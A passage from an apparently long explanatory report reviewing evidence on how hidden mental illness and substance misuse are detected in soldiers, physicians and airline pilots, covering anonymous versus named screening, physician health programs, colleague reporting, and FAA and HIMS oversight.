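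*Medical Licensure Questions and Physician Reluctance to Seek Care for Mental Health Conditions* (Dyrbye et al., 2017) combined a survey of 5,829 US physicians with the license application forms of the states where they worked. Nearly 40% of the physicians said they would be reluctant to seek formal treatment for a mental health condition because of possible consequences for their license. Only about a third of states asked solely about current impairment or did not ask about mental health at all. Physicians had about 21% higher odds of being reluctant in states where both the initial and renewal applications asked about more than current impairment.

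The difference is modest, and the survey cannot show that the forms caused it. Even if they did, most of the reluctance would remain with better wording. Many doctors may not know what their state asks, and hospitals and insurers ask their own questions. The survey also measured what doctors expected to do, and some who said they were reluctant would probably seek help if they became ill enough.

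### The same questions with and without a name

The US Army has better comparisons, because every soldier returning from a deployment must answer questions about mental health. In 2008 Christopher Warner, an Army physician, and his colleagues studied one infantry brigade as it prepared to leave Iraq. All 3,502 soldiers in the study went through the routine screening, which becomes part of their medical record. The researchers also invited 2,500 of them to fill in an anonymous form, and 1,712 did. The form used the same questions about depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts as the routine screening, according to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*.

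For *Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening*, Vannoy, Andrews and colleagues (2017) asked soldiers about suicidal thoughts in three ways: on an anonymous questionnaire, on a research questionnaire linked to their health assessment, and in the assessment itself, where a clinician asked aloud. *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012), a British study, came closest to an experiment. The researchers gave questionnaires to 611 troops in Iraq and asked every other person for a name, service number and address. They assured everyone that commanders would not see the answers and that nobody would refer them for care.

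| Group and problem | Anonymous | Named | Ratio | Who received the named answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US brigade, depression or PTSD | 12.1% | 4.2% | 2.9 | Army clinicians |
| US brigade, suicidal thoughts | 4.7% | 1.2% | 3.9 | Army clinicians |
| US soldiers at two posts, suicidal thoughts, interview | 5.1% | 0.9% | 5.7 | Army clinicians |
| US soldiers at two posts, suicidal thoughts, linked questionnaire | 5.1% | 3.0% | 1.7 | Researchers |
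| UK troops, probable PTSD | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.8 | Researchers |
| UK troops, common mental disorders | 22.9% | 18.1% | 1.3 | Researchers |

Self-selection cannot explain the whole gap in Warner's brigade, so at least some soldiers must have answered the two forms differently. Even if nobody who skipped the anonymous form had symptoms, the roughly 207 soldiers who reported depression or PTSD on it would make up 5.9% of the 3,502, more than the 4.2% the routine screening found. For suicidal thoughts, the same assumption gives 2.3%, compared with 1.2% in the routine screening.

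It is less clear why soldiers underreported symptoms on the routine form. Many believed that reporting symptoms would delay their return home, although the Army never had such a policy. Someone who lied for that reason might have answered honestly a month later. Only 20.3% of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering the routine form honestly, yet that form missed about two-thirds of the cases expected from the anonymous survey's rate. Either soldiers understated their discomfort, or many had another reason for underreporting, such as hurrying through paperwork before going home.

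Among the soldiers Vannoy and colleagues studied, about half of the total drop in reported suicidal thoughts appeared when the questionnaire was linked to a health assessment, and the other half when a clinician asked in person. Concealment is not the only possible cause, because the timing and wording of the questions also differed, as the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's summary, *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* (2018), points out. But 56.4% of those who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously had told nobody about them, including friends and family.

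The British study measured the effect of giving a name when the answers had no consequences. For common mental disorders such as anxiety and depression, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. It was larger for PTSD, but that result rests on 15 people in the anonymous group and five in the named group. Giving a name also affected what troops said about stigma. When asked about obstacles to getting help, 46.6% of the anonymous group agreed that they would be seen as weak, compared with 34.2% of the named group. About 41% of both groups said that getting help would affect their careers. Troops apparently found it easier to admit worrying about their careers than feeling ashamed.

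Taken at face value, the two American studies suggest that an official screening misses between two-thirds and four-fifths of the soldiers who would report a problem anonymously. The British result suggests that the consequences soldiers expect matter more than whether they give their names, at least for ordinary distress. The two armies differ too much for anyone to measure the effect of fear by subtracting one reporting gap from the other. Pilots face consequences at least as serious, but no published comparison has asked one group of pilots the same questions both anonymously and in an official screening, so nobody knows whether the U.S. Army's ratios apply to them.

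Most chatbot users are in neither position. They log in under a name or an email address, but usually do not expect a doctor or employer to read what they write. If expected consequences drive concealment, users may become less open once they learn that a message can trigger an alert. Participants in research on suicidal thoughts already hold back in this way. In *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, researchers repeatedly asked participants about such thoughts during daily life and had safety procedures for worrying answers. Of the 81 people who later answered questions about their honesty, 48 said they had altered what they reported. Experiments in which people confide in a computer test more directly whether they tell software things they would keep from a person.

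### Answers compared with records and later events

Anonymous answers may themselves be wrong, so some researchers have compared named answers with medical records. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) examined forms that US service members completed before deploying to Afghanistan in 2007. Of 465 people with a mental health diagnosis in the past year, only 224 (48.2%) answered yes when the form asked whether they had sought counseling or care for their mental health. Some of the others may have answered honestly, since a person whose family doctor noted depression during a visit about something else might not call that seeking mental health care. For those who did conceal a diagnosis, the military already had it on record and could have found it without asking.

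Medical records also miss some suicide attempts. In *Undetected suicide attempts among US soldiers*, a representative survey of 24,475 enlisted soldiers, 1.3% reported an attempt during their service that did not appear in their medical records. *Detecting Potential Underreporting of Suicide Ideation Among U.S. Military Personnel* inferred suicidal thoughts indirectly, from 497 people's answers to questions about belonging, being a burden and hopelessness. The statistical model predicted suicidal thoughts in about 10% of those who had denied them. These people may have been hiding suicidal thoughts, or the model may have been wrong about them.

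*Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (Naifeh et al., 2025) analyzed more than a million annual health assessments from 452,473 soldiers. According to *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers* (Mason, 2025), soldiers denied having suicidal thoughts in 99.8% of these assessments. Among soldiers who attempted suicide within the next six months, 95% had denied having such thoughts.

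About 5% of the soldiers who went on to attempt suicide had said yes when asked about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.2% of all soldiers. A yes was therefore informative, but the question missed the other 95% of those who attempted suicide. They did not necessarily lie, since their suicidal thoughts may have begun after the assessment. A model built on health care and personnel records did much better without relying on soldiers' answers to the suicide questions. The quarter of soldiers it rated most at risk accounted for 69.5% of the attempts, although a quarter of an army is a very large group to single out.

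Denial is also common among patients whom hospitals already know to be at risk. Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in the hospital or soon after leaving (*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, 2003). Fifty charts recorded the patient's last statement about suicidal thoughts, and 78% of those patients had denied having any. Most of the 76 had entered the hospital because of suicidal thoughts or an attempt, which means many had disclosed the danger before denying it. Some denials may have been true at the time, because the charts show symptoms easing and then returning, often after a short time.

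The 78% figure shows that staff cannot treat denial as proof of safety. It does not show that denial is a warning sign, because Busch and colleagues had no comparison group of patients who survived, many of whom presumably also deny suicidal thoughts. In the week before they died, 79% of the patients had been severely anxious or agitated, which staff could observe even if the patient admitted nothing. That finding also lacks a comparison group, and the two researchers who rated the symptoms knew how every case had ended.

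*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that also included people who survived. About 41% of those who later died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. The figure was 22% outside psychiatric settings, where most working professionals would be. Concealment accounts for an unknown share of the cases in which people expressed no suicidal thoughts, because the studies that followed people over time did so for an average of nine years, long enough for many suicidal crises to begin after the assessment. The proportion of suicides preceded by expressed suicidal thoughts ranged from zero to 97% across studies.

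Most people who disclose suicidal thoughts do not die by suicide. In the studies outside psychiatric settings, 0.3% did, though all may have needed help. In most of the studies, which did not separate passing thoughts from firm intentions, people who expressed suicidal thoughts had about three times the odds of later suicide. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans, the odds were more than eight times as high. Four studies are not many, but they suggest that a stated plan, like the one Sophie Rottenberg typed to ChatGPT, deserves a faster response than a general statement of despair.

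## How physician health programs find people, and how late

Because official questions miss so many people who are hiding an illness, physician health programs have relied since the 1970s on someone else noticing, which usually happens late. The 904 doctors McLellan and colleagues studied had misused alcohol or drugs for five years on average when they entered a program, and 17% had been arrested for an alcohol or drug offense.

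### From a suspicion to five years of testing

Most states require health professionals to report a colleague who is impaired by illness, according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine (2020). Some states exempt clinicians who know about the impairment because they are treating the colleague. In some states, a referral to the physician health program counts as the report, so the licensing board does not have to be told.

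Ross (2003), in *Identifying an Impaired Physician*, advises worried colleagues to call the program, anonymously if they wish, before confronting the doctor themselves, because most addicted doctors deny the problem. The program can then gather relatives, friends and supervisors to confront the doctor as a group. In *The Role of Physician Health Programs in Addiction and Mental Health Care* (2026), Scott Humphreys, a psychiatrist who directs Colorado's program, suggests starting more gently, by sitting down with the colleague over coffee and asking how they are.

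Few of the doctors in the older study came entirely of their own accord. A licensing board, hospital, insurer or other agency had formally required 55% of them to enter, and families, colleagues or employers had pushed the other 45% with the implied threat of formal action. In Colorado today, two-thirds to 80% of participants come voluntarily, although Humphreys says the figure depends on how one defines voluntary. A doctor who enters after a spouse's ultimatum would be "informally mandated" in the older study but might count as a volunteer in Colorado. Everyone in the older study had misused alcohol or drugs, while substance problems make up only about 20% of Colorado's referrals, which are most often for burnout, depression and anxiety.

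In Colorado, a psychiatrist and a second clinician then evaluate the doctor, but other programs send doctors to specialist centers. According to the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *North Carolina Physicians Health Program* (2014), an evaluation in that state could take four days and cost the doctor about $4,500. If the evaluators find a problem, the doctor signs the contract described earlier.

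McLellan and colleagues found that 78% of the doctors they studied went into residential treatment, for an average of 72 days. Six to nine months of outpatient sessions followed. Nearly all the treatment used the 12-step approach of Alcoholics Anonymous. Doctors who did well could return to work under supervision about six months after treatment began.

For the next several years, the doctors phoned the program every workday to learn whether they had to give a sample that day. At first they were tested about four times a month, later once or twice. Staff watched about three-quarters of the collections, and a typical test covered 20 substances. Monitors also made unannounced visits to the doctors' workplaces. A positive test seldom ended a career. Most programs responded with a new evaluation, more treatment or closer monitoring, and 42% also reported the incident to a licensing board, hospital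 or other body. A second positive test almost always led to a formal report to the board.

There is no such test for depression. When a doctor returns to work after a severe episode, Humphreys's program chooses one person at the workplace to report whether the doctor is engaging with colleagues again and has regained energy. This is useful when the illness is already known, but it depends on how the doctor comes across at work, which is the impression a person who conceals an illness works hardest to control.

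### What the outcome records show

McLellan and colleagues could follow 802 of the 904 doctors. Of these, 515 completed their contracts and 132 had theirs extended, often because of a relapse or missed requirements. These two groups made up 81% of the doctors followed. The other 155 failed: 85 gave up their licenses voluntarily, 48 lost them after a serious relapse, and 22 died.

The same study has a second figure of 81%, which is easy to confuse with the first. Among the 647 doctors who completed or continued the program, 81% never tested positive during an average of 56 months and 94 tests. This figure excludes everyone who failed the program. Of all 802 doctors, 521 (65%) stayed in the program and never tested positive.

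Five years after entering a program, 631 of the 802 doctors tracked (79%) were licensed and working. Of the 102 who were not tracked, 78 had transferred to another state's program, generally in good standing, and 24 had moved away without telling anyone, perhaps to escape monitoring. Counting all 102 as failures would lower the rate to 70%, which is too pessimistic given how many had transferred.

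Thirty of the 802 had died, six by suicide. Six deaths are too few for a precise rate, but they are far more than one would expect in a general-population group of this size over five years. A doctor may still be in great danger after a program has found them, though the records cannot show whether the addiction, the investigation or the threat to a career contributed to the suicides.

The study had no control group. McLellan and colleagues compare their results with ordinary addiction treatment, after which 40 to 60% of patients relapse within six months. But doctors risk losing their licenses, and these doctors received much longer treatment and monitoring than most patients, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the treatment, the testing or that risk. Of the 42 programs that volunteered, only the 16 studied had suitable electronic records, and they may have been among the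 best run. Program staff collected the data under the researchers' supervision, and one of the four researchers worked for Alabama's program. Lawson and Boyd (2018), two critics of the programs, argue in *How broad are state physician health program descriptions of physician impairment?* that the effectiveness claims cannot be fully trusted because people connected with the programs or their treatment centers did most of the research.

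A newer study with less favorable results, *Monitoring outcomes of substance use disorder among healthcare professionals in Utah* (Olufemi, Merlo and colleagues, 2025), examined the records of 183 people in a program that also takes nurses, pharmacists, dentists and others.

| | McLellan and colleagues | Olufemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 904 physicians in 16 states' programs | 183 health professionals in Utah, 18% of them physicians |
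| Years of entry | 1995–2001 | 2013–2024 |
| Average misuse before entry | 5 years | 4.6 years |
| Completed the contract | 64%, plus 16% with an extended contract | 81% of the 102 people with five-year records |
| Returned to substance use | 19% of those who completed or continued | 46% of all participants |
| License after five years | 79% licensed and working | 75% fully licensed |

The paper gives both 46% and 49% because the higher figure leaves out eight people whose records were incomplete. Utah's relapse rate is more than twice the older one, but the Utah researchers included people who later dropped out and relapses that participants reported themselves. Most participants were nurses and other non-physicians, who had less access to intensive treatment. The program recommended residential care to only 28%. The Utah physicians relapsed less often than the nurses, but that comparison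 included only 18 physicians, and the difference could be due to chance.

Participants in Utah had been ill for anywhere from one month to 40 years before entry. A few very long histories pull up the average of 4.6 years, so the typical participant had probably been ill for less time than that. Each additional year was associated with about 14% higher odds of relapse, after adjustment for age, injuries and other factors. If that is right, a five-year delay roughly doubles the odds. But the estimate comes from only 102 people, and without the adjustments the link was weaker and could have been due to chance. Earlier detection probably helps, but these records are weak evidence for it.

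The averages are counted from the start of the misuse. They don't measure how long a doctor hid it from everyone, because a spouse or partner may have known for years before anybody called the program.

### Whether work really suffers last

One explanation for the delay is that addicted doctors protect their work until the end. In *Impaired physicians*, Talbott and Benson (1980) described characteristic changes in six areas of a doctor's life. The doctor first withdraws from community and family, then changes jobs, often repeatedly. Physical health deteriorates next, and the doctor stops functioning at the office or hospital only at the end. Their published summary gives this order but no figures. Two decades later Ross wrote, without a reference, that job performance "is often the last dimension to suffer." He took his list of warning signs from a textbook chapter that Talbott had co-written.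 Other reviews for doctors make the same claim in nearly the same words.

The claim seems to rest on what experienced clinicians remember, and their patients are not a representative sample because they are the doctors whom somebody eventually caught. A surgeon whose work failed first may have lost the job for incompetence without anyone looking for an addiction, and one who recovered privately never becomes their patient. Work could also decline early without anyone recording it, because a hospital may not measure small declines in the quality of care, while relatives see a doctor's home life every day. A proper test would follow a large group of doctors from before anyone knew who would fall ill, and track how they do at home and at work.

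Even in Talbott and Benson's account, some work-related signs appear before the end, because repeated job changes come second. Humphreys lists withdrawal from colleagues, loss of interest in work, irritability and stepping back from responsibilities among the earliest signs. This list also reflects one clinician's experience, but it fits the older account if conduct at work changes before competence does. In that case, a manager who looks only at errors and output would miss signs that were visible at work.

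All of this concerns addiction, which usually develops over years. There is little reason to expect a sudden psychosis or a manic episode to follow the same order.

### Why colleagues stay silent

Doctors do not always report colleagues they know to be impaired. Eric Campbell, a health policy researcher, and his colleagues surveyed 1,662 US doctors in 2003 and 2004. According to the Commonwealth Fund's summary, 96% agreed that doctors should report impaired or incompetent colleagues, but 45% of those who knew of one had failed to report at least once. Some later accounts exaggerate this finding. For example, Relias Media's *Physicians may not report their impaired colleagues* states that over half of doctors keep their concerns to themselves, although the 45% includes doctors who said they "usually" reported.

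*Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences Related to Impaired and Incompetent Colleagues*, by DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, reports a larger survey from 2009, which 1,891 doctors answered, 64% of those eligible. In the previous three years, 309 of them (17%) had direct knowledge of an impaired or incompetent colleague, and 67% of those 309 had reported the most recent case. Campbell's earlier survey asked whether doctors always reported such colleagues, so the 67% is not evidence that reporting had improved.

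The 309 also said whether any of seven reasons had ever kept them from reporting in those three years:

- 19% assumed that somebody else was already dealing with it.
- 15% expected a report to change nothing.
- 12% feared retribution.
- 10% did not see reporting as their job.
- 9% expected the colleague to be punished excessively.
- 8% did not know how to report, and another 8% thought the same could easily happen to them, according to American Medical News (2010).

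These are percentages of all doctors who knew of such a colleague, including those who always reported, so each reason was more common among the doctors who had kept quiet. About three-quarters of doctors in hospitals and universities had reported the latest case, compared with 44% of those in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in small practices may not know the procedure, or may fear losing referrals they depend on from other doctors. Doctors trained abroad and those from underrepresented minorities also reported less than half of the time.

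The true reporting rate is probably lower than 67%, because people dislike admitting they failed in a duty. The survey covered incompetence as well as illness, and some of the doctors may have misjudged their colleagues. More fundamentally, it could count only cases that somebody had noticed, so even if doctors reported every case they knew about, the well-hidden ones would remain.

Doctors may be less likely to report a colleague for mental illness than for drinking. *Would You Report an Impaired Physician?* (Reese, 2018) describes a Medscape survey of 7,500 doctors, in which 78% said they would report an impaired colleague and 18% were unsure. One pediatrician said they would probably report drug or alcohol problems but not a mental health problem. A surgeon called formal reporting "unleashing the hounds." An emergency physician who had reported a colleague regretted it, because the man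 lost his license and did not get the treatment he needed. These are individual comments, and nobody counted how many doctors share them.

The fear has some basis. *Patterns in Actions Against Physician Licenses Related to Substance Use and Psychological Impairment*, a study of 5,032 actions against US doctors' licenses between 2004 and 2020, found that actions involving substance use or psychological impairment were more likely than others to bring indefinite penalties and emergency measures. These are the most severe cases, so they are weak evidence of how boards treat a doctor with treated depression. But in an older survey that Lawson and Boyd cite, 13 of 35 medical board directors thought a diagnosis of mental illness was enough by itself to justify a sanction.

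### Warning signs and complaints

Many programs publish lists of warning signs to help colleagues decide when to act. Lawson and Boyd collected 571 signs from program websites in 23 states (counting the District of Columbia) and tested how many ordinary people the signs would fit. They drew 25 at random, replaced the few that applied only to health workers, and asked 199 Americans with full-time jobs about them through an online work platform. Half of the respondents answered narrow questions, such as whether they had been irritable, and the rest answered broad ones, such as whether they had ever been irritable.

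| Warning sign | Narrow question | Broad question |
|---|---|---|
| Easily agitated or irritable | 42.7% | 86.5% |
| Low or elevated self-esteem | 37.9% | 81.3% |
| Neglected social commitments | 30.1% | 47.9% |
| Impaired or decreased work performance | 18.4% | 43.8% |
| Constant sadness or tearfulness | 14.6% | 41.7% |
| More complaints from customers or clients | 4.9% | 13.5% |
| Drunk-driving arrest or violation | 4.9% | 8.3% |

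According to one program's website, showing more than one sign is likely to be "a reliable indicator" of a problem. That rule would flag 59% of the people who answered the narrow questions and 96% of those who answered the broad ones.

The study has weaknesses that support its critics' case. Respondents described themselves, and a colleague cannot see low self-esteem or know about every missed dinner. Most of the narrow questions also did not specify a time period, whereas a colleague would look for a recent change. Some respondents may have been unwell. The study had no group of people known to be impaired, so it measured how common the signs are among workers in general but not among impaired people. Even so, the more common signs on these lists are of little use in distinguishing a doctor in trouble from one having a bad month.

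A rare and well-documented sign is more predictive, but it still produces mostly false alarms. Many states automatically refer any doctor with a drunk-driving arrest or conviction to the program. According to Humphreys, only about 10 to 20% of people evaluated after a single such incident turn out to have a substance use disorder. That percentage is the incident's positive predictive value for the diagnosis. The programs can tolerate so many false alarms because each one leads only to an evaluation, though the doctor may have to pay for it and worry about the result.

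Complaints from patients or co-workers are another comparatively rare sign. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has systems for reporting both. But complaints are not a test for mental illness, since doctors can be rude without being ill, or suicidal and still unfailingly polite. If a doctor's work suffers only late in the decline, complaints about it will also come late.

### The charge of coercion

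J. Wesley Boyd, a psychiatrist who worked with physician health programs for 18 years, thinks they have too much power. He writes in *Deciding Whether To Refer a Colleague to a Physician Health Program* (Boyd, 2015) that a doctor sent to a program by an employer or board generally has to follow every recommendation or risk losing their license. Insurance usually does not cover the evaluation or the treatment. Many treatment centers depend on the programs for patients and sponsor their meetings, so each side has a financial reason to please the other. A doctor who uses alcohol-based hand sanitizer all day can test weakly positive for alcohol, and Boyd has known programs to report such results to the board. Doctors in many states had no way to appeal, and getting one in Massachusetts took a lawsuit.

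Complaints of this kind led the state auditor in North Carolina to investigate, with Boyd as a consultant. Outside experts reviewed a random sample of 110 files from the 1,140 doctors the program had evaluated over ten years. Every file contained enough evidence to justify the referral to a treatment center. The auditors found no indications of abuse, but they also found that abuse could have gone undetected. Doctors could not see their own files or attend the committee meeting that decided their complaint, while the directors whose assessment they disputed presented the case and helped decide it. Members of the licensing board, who could take away a doctor's license, sat on the same committee and might recognize a doctor who had come forward confidentially. Treatment centers had paid $13,700 toward a program retreat, and 11 of the 82 doctors treated in 2012 were evaluated and treated at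 the same center.

Both sides can cite this audit. Finding no unjustified referrals in a sample of 110 rules out widespread abuse, but about 30 of the 1,140 could still have been unjustified. The experts also relied on files written by the program and its evaluators, which would not necessarily show that an evaluation was biased. The files contained nothing about doctors who had stayed away because they feared the program.

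North Carolina fixed most of what the auditors criticized. The licensing board withdrew its three members from the committee before the original audit appeared. The *North Carolina Physicians Health Program Follow-Up Audit* (North Carolina Office of the State Auditor, 2019) found that doctors could read their files and take a dispute to three medical professionals with no ties to the program or the board. Seven had done so in two years, out of 332 cases. The problems were therefore not inherent in the model, although North Carolina's changes don't show whether other states have fixed their programs.

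Defenders reply that boards and employers, not the programs, compel doctors to participate, and that the programs offer an alternative to discipline. In Undark's *The Delicate Path of Treating Addiction Among Doctors* (2024), one program leader said that many doctors balk at first but that almost all long-term participants are "exceedingly grateful." That may be true, but the least grateful are likely to have left before they became long-term participants. McLellan and colleagues make the better argument that if addiction were only punished, people would be less willing to refer a colleague, and more doctors would go on practicing while ill.

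Humphreys says that doctors who are forced into treatment do about as well as those who choose it. If so, pressure does not make treatment less effective. But the comparison doesn't show whether pressure keeps other doctors away, because it includes only doctors who were treated. The American Academy of Addiction Psychiatry (2021) warned that forcing treating clinicians to report colleagues to the board might drive some doctors out of treatment. That is plausible, given what doctors say in surveys, but nobody has measured how many doctors this would affect.

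### Ways to reach people sooner

Some states try to remove the threat for doctors who seek help early. Under what Humphreys calls a "safe haven" model, doctors can get help through the program without telling the licensing board, either directly or on their license applications. Colorado's board knows of only about 20% of the participants there. The program can still report a doctor who refuses its recommendations and may be unsafe, which happens once or twice a year. Humphreys recalls breaking confidentiality over substance use three or four times in 17 years, during which the program saw about 7,000 doctors.

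Critics worry that such rules hide dangerous doctors. The Colorado figures suggest that privacy and safety rarely conflict openly, at least in the program's own judgment. They do not show that doctors come forward sooner than in other states. Testing that would require knowing how long participants had been ill in states with and without a safe harbor, and whether those who came voluntarily would have found help anyway.

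The ACP also wants licensing boards to ask about a doctor's current condition instead of their history, and to treat mental and physical illness alike. In 2018 Lawson and Boyd saw almost no progress over the previous decade. The survey by Dyrbye and colleagues suggests that most of doctors' reluctance to seek mental health care would remain even where boards narrowed their questions.

The University of California, San Diego, offers doctors an anonymous screening that puts them in touch with a counselor. The screening can reach doctors before a colleague notices a problem or a patient complains. But it cannot show whether doctors who ignore it are healthier than those who respond or less willing to trust that it is anonymous.

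## How pilots are screened, reported and supported

Airline pilots must pass a medical examination every year or every six months, depending on age. This gives aviation a regular chance to find illness, which medicine lacks because US doctors do not need such an examination to keep their licenses. A pilot's decline can also come to light if the pilot reports it or a colleague speaks up.

### The medical examination

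Aeromedical examiners identify substance misuse in about 0.5% of annual examinations, while general screening typically finds it in more than 14% of people, according to the National Academies' *Substance Misuse Programs in Commercial Aviation* (2023). Congress ordered the study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The study's expert committee wants examiners to screen pilots more rigorously.

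The rates at which examiners and general screening find substance misuse probably measure different things. Examiners would be missing at least 27 out of 28 cases if they should find as many as general screening does. But general screening often uses a short questionnaire that flags risky drinking or drug use for a doctor to follow up, and some of the people it flags have no disorder. Recording substance misuse may ground a pilot for months, so examiners probably record it only when they are fairly certain. Examiners also see the same pilots every year, and if they identified different ones each time, they would identify about 5% of pilots over ten annual examinations.

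A less likely explanation for the gap is that pilots drink less than other people. The committee cites estimates that 8 to 15% of pilots misuse substances, roughly the same as in the general population, although little validated data supports them. A narrow definition cannot explain the gap, because the FAA's definitions of abuse and dependence cover some pilots whom a psychiatrist would not diagnose with a disorder. That should raise the examiners' figure.

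Even if the lowest estimate is right, 80 of every 1,000 pilots have a problem, and one round of examinations identifies about five (6%) of them. Some of the other 75 may already be in treatment, but the examination is still a poor way to find cases.

The figures do not show whether examiners are not asking about mental health or pilots are not disclosing problems. According to an older 50SkyShades article, *The FAA says airline pilots don't need psychological testing*, examiners did not have to ask specific mental health questions and judged a pilot's state of mind from the conversation. The committee recommends screening tools that researchers have validated for this population and setting. The setting matters because a questionnaire that works well with patients who want help may work badly with pilots who fear losing their certificates. The US Army's official screening similarly missed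 most of the soldiers who would have reported a problem anonymously.

The 0.5% figure also covers only substance misuse, and examiners are unlikely to do better with depression, which no blood test reveals. On its *Pilot Mental Fitness* page, the FAA cites a July 2023 inspector general's report that found the agency had "comprehensive procedures to evaluate pilots' psychological health." This finding is compatible with the committee's criticism, because the FAA could thoroughly evaluate every reported illness even if most went unreported.

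### What pilots have to declare

Pilots report their medical history and recent visits to health professionals on an FAA form before each examination. The committee accepted that the FAA expects complete openness for the sake of safety. But it warned that this expectation may lead pilots to avoid any care the FAA could learn about, or to lie on the form, and that doing so probably makes accidents more likely.

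The committee suggested that the form could ask only whether a pilot had sought mental health care, not when or why. The FAA could also stop requiring a pilot's full medical record unless there were signs of a condition such as psychosis or suicidal thinking. Both changes are meant to encourage more pilots to disclose, though examiners would know less about each pilot who does. The committee conceded that the FAA might first need safeguards against short-term risks.

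The reporting rules are also hard to follow. Many employers offer an employee assistance program, a counseling service that staff can use without going through their own doctor. AOPA writes that pilots have to report using one only if it leads to a referral for psychiatric evaluation or treatment, but that the FAA's guidance is inconsistent. AOPA wants pilots to report only visits that result in a diagnosis or treatment, so that they can talk to someone before a problem becomes an illness.

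According to the FAA, about 20% of mental health diagnoses lead to an initial deferral, which means the pilot cannot fly until the agency resolves the case. The rate of final denials is much lower, but it covers applicants who disclosed any health issue, including purely physical ones, so a pilot with depression cannot use it to estimate their own risk. A deferral is more likely than a denial and may be long. AOPA reports that the FAA receives more than 450,000 medical applications a year and delays half of them, often because documents are missing.

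The FAA has made disclosure easier for some pilots. According to AOPA's *FAA updates mental health certification guidance*, examiners can themselves certify applicants with up to two past diagnoses of uncomplicated anxiety, depression or related conditions if the applicants have taken no psychiatric medication for two years and answer a questionnaire satisfactorily. The change helps people who recovered some time ago more than those who are ill now.

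In 2026 the agency also published guidance encouraging pilots to seek counseling early. The NBAA (2026) called this an important shift because the FAA no longer presented therapy as a possible red flag. Ryan, in *FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide*, thought the guidance appeared to add resources without changing the underlying rules. Clearer guidance may be enough for pilots who avoid therapists because they misunderstand the rules, but it will not help those who understand the rules and fear the delay.

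### Fellow pilots and HIMS

Before 1974 the FAA had no program that encouraged pilots to get treatment for a substance problem and then return to work. The pilots' union, ALPA, created HIMS that year with a federal research grant and cooperation from the FAA and the airlines. It was originally meant to study whether such a program could work for pilots with alcohol problems, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Prescribing a Treatment Upgrade*.

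HIMS depends on pilots being willing to approach a colleague. The union's involvement should make that easier, because a pilot who raises a colleague's drinking can offer a way back to flying. It may also ease the worries that a report would achieve nothing or bring excessive punishment, both of which kept some doctors from reporting colleagues.

More than 90% of the pilots in HIMS had an alcohol use disorder. About 4% misused stimulants and fewer than 2% misused opioids. Colleagues have a relatively good chance of noticing drinking, since crews often stay in the same hotel between flights and a pilot may smell of alcohol at work. A depressed pilot who goes straight to his room may only seem tired.

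Because crews keep changing, ten colleagues in a row might each notice that a pilot is quiet and sleeping badly, and reasonably take it for a bad week. Someone would have to collect their impressions to recognize a trend, but pilots would probably see such a record as surveillance.

The FAA used to require a report from the chief pilot, a senior manager, when a pilot applied to fly on antidepressants. In 2026 it dropped this requirement for most such cases but kept it for substance dependence cases handled through HIMS, according to Ryan. The FAA loses one source of information about how a pilot is doing at work, but an applicant no longer has to involve a manager in a psychiatric case. The loss may be small, since the Germanwings co-pilot's manager noticed nothing.

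HIMS treats roughly 1.5% of pilots and has an unconfirmed estimate that 8 to 12% have a substance use disorder. If that estimate is right, it treats between one in eight and one in five of the pilots who need it. The committee did not specify in its conclusions whether the 1.5% covers one year or a longer period. If HIMS took in a new 1.5% every year, it could reach a large share of affected pilots over a career. Some pilots may also get treatment privately, where neither the FAA nor HIMS would count them. The committee therefore could not determine how many go untreated, and it was troubled that the FAA and Congress could not either.

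### Whether HIMS works

The FAA and others regard HIMS as the gold standard for substance misuse programs in transportation, but a National Academies committee found too little evidence to support that reputation. HIMS and the FAA claim that the program succeeds, but the committee could not confirm this because HIMS would not give it the necessary records.

According to the National Academies' account of the dispute, the committee repeatedly asked HIMS to give a single statistician outcome data with names removed. The committee promised confidentiality and oversight by an ethics board. When HIMS refused, the committee proposed alternatives, including having HIMS staff do the analysis, but HIMS rejected those too.

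The committee also invited pilots and flight attendants to describe their experiences. More than 1,000 flight attendants replied, but only nine pilots did. The committee saw no sign that ALPA had circulated the invitation widely, so the low number of pilot replies does not show a lack of interest. Pilots invited to a public workshop were advised not to take part after talking to union representatives and senior airline staff. In the end, the committee heard from only two pilots, both of whom held leadership positions in HIMS.

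ALPA answered that its database has limited capacity to produce advanced insights. The committee found this hard to reconcile with the HIMS website, which presents findings from the same data. If the records are too poor for an outside statistician to use, they can't support public claims of success either.

Confidentiality would be a better defense, because pilots enter HIMS with a great deal to lose, and in a small group a detailed record can identify someone even without a name. But HIMS could have avoided that problem by having its own staff analyze the records, so that none left the program.

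The missing data are not evidence that HIMS fails, but as with the physician health programs, a success rate would mean little without knowing how many pilots entered, dropped out or later relapsed. The committee wants the FAA to require HIMS to record how many pilots contact it, how many it refers, what treatment they get and how they do in the long term.

It could compare HIMS's methods with research on treatment elsewhere. On that basis, it praised the program's use of peers to support recovery but criticized the standard 30 days of residential treatment, which HIMS emphasizes whatever the diagnosis. That policy follows the American Society of Addiction Medicine's advice for people in safety-sensitive jobs, but 30 days may be more than some pilots need and too little for others.

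Some features of HIMS may also deter pilots from entering early. Participants must give the program access to all their treatment records, which helps it check compliance but exposes anything else they tell a therapist. If the records reveal a second disqualifying condition, such as a serious mental illness, a pilot may lose the certificate even after stopping drinking. Large airlines with strong union contracts also often give pilots more financial support, while pilots at small carriers may have much less protection during treatment and medical leave.

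### Peer support in Europe

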